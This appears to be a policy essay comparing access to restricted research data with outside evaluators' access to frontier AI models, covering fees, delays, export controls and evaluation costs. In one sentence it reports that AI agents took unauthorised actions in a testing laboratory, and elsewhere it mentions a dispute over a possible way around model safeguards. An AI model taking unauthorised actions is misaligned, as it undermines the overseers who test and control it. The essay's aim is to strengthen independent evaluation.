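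Many people can't apply. Applicants, including US citizens, must have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months and must belong to a US institution. The Bureau suspends their clearance if they work abroad for three months or more during the project. Four agencies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service, accept only US citizens. So an economist in London who doubts a result based on these records can't check it, however expert or well funded they are.

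Some researchers may work from home, but this doesn't help anyone abroad. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, researchers who work from home must start their first project in a centre and let an administrator inspect their home office by video at least once a year. Every dataset in the project must also qualify for remote access.

The fees come from several organisations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* says the Bureau does not charge researchers directly for its own data, but recovers some costs from the universities and institutes that host the centres. These hosts may pass the costs on to researchers. The University of Pennsylvania's centre is free for the university's own researchers. PFSRDC's *Data Access Fees* gives the customary rate across the network for outsiders. The table adds the charges of the National Center for Health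 Statistics (NCHS) and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

| What the researcher pays for | Charge |
|---|---|
| Use of a centre, if the researcher's institution is not a member | $15,000–$20,000 per project per year |
| NCHS health data | At least $3,000 per project, and in some cases $1,800 for clearance |
| BEA economic data, at 2026 rates | $7,644 for the first year, $1,992 for each later year |
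| Linking the researcher's own records on individuals to the Census Bureau's | At least $25,000 per dataset |

A three-year project using BEA data would cost a researcher from a non-member university about $57,000 to $72,000, compared with about $11,600 for a researcher at Penn. Because the fees are annual, someone who needs the data for only two weeks to check a study may have to pay for a whole year.

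### French prices

Access in France is much cheaper. Under its *Price List*, in force since January 2023, CASD charges research institutions €253 a month for one user on a small server, plus €37 for the terminal. The minimum contract is a year, so the cheapest project costs €3,480. This price includes 20 manually checked outputs, and ten more cost €318, or about €32 each. Students and postdoctoral researchers get discounts.

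CASD also rents separate secure workspaces to companies and public bodies. The smallest, with one user and one terminal, costs €2,120 to set up and €717 a month, or €10,724 for the first year before tax. An AI developer could rent a similar workspace as a neutral site for a test, but the large GPU systems the test would need have no published price.

The research rates are low partly because they are subsidised. CASD states that its access fees cover only part of its running costs, and members of its consortium contribute voluntarily. In *Données sensibles pour la recherche scientifique*, its director, Gadouche (2025), listed finding money to lower researchers' prices among the remaining tasks.

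CASD can also spread its costs over many users, of whom 1,956 were active in May 2025. A secure laboratory for AI models would have far fewer. If it cost $5 million a year and served 20 evaluators, each would have to pay $250,000 a year, compared with $2,500 if there were 2,000 users. This is a good reason for governments or developers to cover the fixed costs, at least at first.

Gadouche's slides mention CASD terminals in Canada, Australia and the United States for pilot projects on Facebook and Instagram data. The American centres forbid all work from overseas. Researchers can evidently work remotely with some sensitive data from another country, so the American rule is a choice about risk.

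### Genetic data is free but expensive to keep

NIH charges nothing for access to dbGaP, its archive of human genetic data. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), users spend only their time, an estimated 9,784 hours a year across all the forms, or roughly the work of five full-time people.

That estimate covers the forms, but the security rules probably cost universities much more. UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* explains that, since 25 January 2025, anyone making or renewing a request must keep the data on computers that meet a federal security standard, and that the university can't approve requests until they do. In October 2025, Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* announced a pause in its researchers' access while more than 25 internal teams worked through 110 security controls. Wake Forest hoped to finish by January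 and promised to finish by the end of March. A small college with one interested geneticist probably can't spread this work over many projects, as a large medical centre can.

*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* reports that a straightforward application for controlled genomic data takes two to three months on average, and a complicated one up to six. A request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and required approval from Canada's Finance Ministry. BioData Catalyst, a research platform that uses dbGaP approvals, gives a range of two to six months.

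Part of the delay may come from the committees that review requests. In a survey of their members, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* found that 37 per cent of committees need all their members to process a request, and that 17 per cent receive more than 100 requests a month. The work was not explicitly part of the job description for 71 per cent of members.

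Only permanent staff at about the level of a professor or senior researcher may apply for dbGaP data, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows can use the data if someone eligible supervises the project. A junior scientist who doubts a supervisor's published result would therefore need another senior scientist to supervise the check.

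Since 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has also barred access by institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending existing projects in those countries (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). A laboratory in Shanghai that had published a finding from this data can no longer rerun its analysis to answer a critic.

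NIH may soon have to handle more requests for data. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, warned that many independent archives probably can't meet the new restrictions, so more data will have to go into NIH's own archives. It asked for money to expand both storage and the review of requests.

### Who never applies

An agency's records cover only the people who applied. Someone who sees a $20,000 fee or a residence rule may give up before applying, and nobody counts them. Given these rules, the missing people are probably disproportionately junior, abroad or at poorer universities. Counting them would require surveying researchers who had a question that required the data, including those who chose another question instead.

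Budget cuts have made access worse for some who do qualify. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that American statistical agencies had substantially fewer staff and less purchasing power than in early 2025, though several had started hiring again. By June 2026, the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped taking applications for restricted data and paused its review of existing ones, and the IRS had postponed its joint research programme without setting a new date, so there is currently no waiting time to report for either.

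SSRS's *Public Data User Survey Report* (2026) found that recent changes to federal statistics had a major effect on the work of 54 per cent of the data users it surveyed, and a minor effect on another 39 per cent. The survey covered federal data in general, so it doesn't show how many people lost access to restricted records.

### Four weeks to test a model

Evaluators usually wait less time for access to AI models than researchers wait for restricted data, but they also get much less time to work. The European Union's code of practice recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had half that with Mythos 5.1, and outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, as Charnock and colleagues report.

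Adding staff makes up for only part of the lost time. Eight people working for one week and two people working for four weeks both put in 40 days of work, but the pair has time to study the model's failures, change their tools and try again several times. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tools for the particular model or rerun tests that went wrong.

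The American data centres' procedure would be too slow for testing AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. If an evaluator applied to test Fable 5 on its release date and the application took the Census Bureau's maximum of 12 weeks, approval would come on the day Fable 5.1 was released, and the evaluator would still need clearance. Developers should therefore vet organisations and their staff in advance, so that an evaluator can start as soon as a model is ready.

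Some outsiders can now apply to use a Mythos model through one of two Anthropic programmes, one for security teams and the other for life scientists. Neither is specifically for checking Anthropic's claims, and someone who wants to test whether Mythos 5.2 can automate AI research doesn't clearly belong in either. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which would worry an evaluator whose test questions are secret.

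### Who got the Mythos models in 2026

In 2026, access to the Mythos models came to depend on governments as well as on Anthropic. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the White House published an executive order on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos. The order provides for the American government to preview certain new models before any other organisation, though developers' participation is voluntary. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular model qualifies.

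Ten days later, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order was stricter than the rules for American data, since the Census Bureau considers where applicants live and NIH considers where their institution is. It excluded even a foreign researcher who lived in California and worked for an American university. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to be sure of complying. RUSI attributes the order to national security concerns and a disagreement about a possible way around the models' safeguards.

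The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. Anthropic's announcements confirm that Mythos 5 became unavailable and that the government later lifted its export controls. But the second announcement mentions restored access only for "a set of US organizations", so it doesn't show when foreign users got the model back.

According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. TNW had not verified the report and noted that Anthropic had given no public explanation.

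The British government neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic had withheld the model. The Cabinet Office told ITPro, for its article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Anthropic had not replied to ITPro when the article appeared.

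METR, an American organisation, had tested Mythos 5.1, presumably before the release, which supports one part of the report. It doesn't show that the American government's testers also had the model, or why the British ones didn't. Anthropic hasn't explained, so any reason is a guess. It might have been short of time, wary of Washington after the June order, or unhappy with the institute, which had reported in August that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions in its laboratory.

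Europe's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 around the same time, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still didn't have, according to Bloomberg. ENISA's results could still help check Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5, but they would come too late to influence how Anthropic released it.

Miles Brundage, whose organisation took part in the Gemini pilots, called the British episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected similar episodes because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. One missed model is weak evidence of a policy, especially since OpenAI had just let the institute test OpenAI's model. But Britain published the most informative outside test of Mythos Preview,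 so losing its access would do more harm than losing that of most other evaluators.

### The price of one evaluation

Published prices allow a rough estimate of what a serious evaluation costs. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose an evaluator repeats the British institute's two network attacks with 50 attempts at each instead of ten, using 100 million tokens per attempt. If a tenth of the tokens are output, the average price per million is:

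0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $11.20

The evaluator would also need practice runs to improve its prompts and tools. The table is based on an assumed 20-day test, with half as many practice runs as scored ones. The staff costs are guesses because neither developers nor evaluators publish these costs.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scored attempts | 100 attempts | $112,000 |
| Practice attempts | 50 attempts | $56,000 |
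| Evaluator's staff | Five people at $1,000 a day each | $100,000 |
| Developer's staff | Two people at $2,000 a day each | $80,000 |
| Total | | $348,000 |

The total depends heavily on how much text the model generates. If half the tokens were output, the token cost would rise from $168,000 to $360,000 and the total to $540,000. Attempts that finish early, or discounts on text the model has already processed, would lower the total. The estimate also excludes the cost of building the simulated networks, which could be expensive, though an evaluator can reuse them to test other models.

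For this money, the evaluator could measure each success rate to within about 14 percentage points if the true rate was near 50 per cent. Showing that a success rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $335,000 in tokens for a single network.

Most universities could not easily afford this, but a large developer could. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners would buy the tokens for nearly 600 of these evaluations at Mythos 5.2's prices, and the tokens presumably cost Anthropic less than it charges.

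Delaying a release might cost a developer more than the tokens or staff needed for an evaluation. A four-week delay is a third of the time between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer could avoid the delay by announcing a model on time and marking its more contentious claims as unchecked until the evaluators finish. That would work for a withheld model, since the public isn't waiting to buy it.

### Access by right and by permission

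The British institute had no legal right to access Mythos 5.1, so it would have had no legal basis to contest a refusal. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American order's classified threshold. The contrast is fair, but a government's right of access doesn't necessarily let anyone else see the results.

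Burnat and Davidson found that social media companies were slow to provide the access that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. RUSI reports that AI developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may speak more openly to an invited evaluator such as METR than to an office that can punish it. Compulsory access is better for getting a test done at all, but voluntary access may produce more useful help from the developer's staff.

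The developers' case against broad access is partly about outsiders' capacity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations can assess models rigorously and securely. It adds that a full replication takes substantial time and computing power, and may be impossible if it requires company secrets or systems that the developer can't share securely. Evaluators also use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

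Charnock and colleagues accept several of these concerns. Developers would need staff to set up and supervise access, and those with the right experience may be busy. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But they think precautions from other industries, such as a dedicated contact person and standard terms, would probably deal with most of these problems.

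Developers helped to create the shortage of good evaluators. An organisation can't easily hire and train experts for work that may consist of one week's access to one model, with no promise of more. Regular access would let evaluators build up staff and reuse their tools, which would also reduce the burden on developers.

The Forum recommends that scarce evaluators concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold for action. Mythos 5.1's ability to automate research fits this description. An evaluator with a month would learn more from rerunning CoBench, Anthropic's private test of that ability, than from repeating ten routine benchmarks.

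Data agencies also offer a compromise between guaranteeing access and granting it as a favour. Nobody has a right to American census records, but applicants can read the criteria beforehand and usually get a decision within a fixed time. NIH's committees must give a reason when they reject a request for genetic data. An AI developer could adopt the same rules without promising to admit everyone. If Anthropic had done so, the public would know whether it turned down the British institute for lack of time, for security or because of American policy.

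None of this would settle a conflict between governments. If the EU's AI Office demanded access to a model while an American order barred foreign nationals from using it, the developer could not obey both. RUSI expects American restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models and using openly available ones, many of them Chinese. Evaluators in those countries could test these models, but that wouldn't help them check a claim about Mythos. A foreign institute could partly protect itself by training a trusted American evaluator to run its tests, so that testing could continue if the institute lost access.
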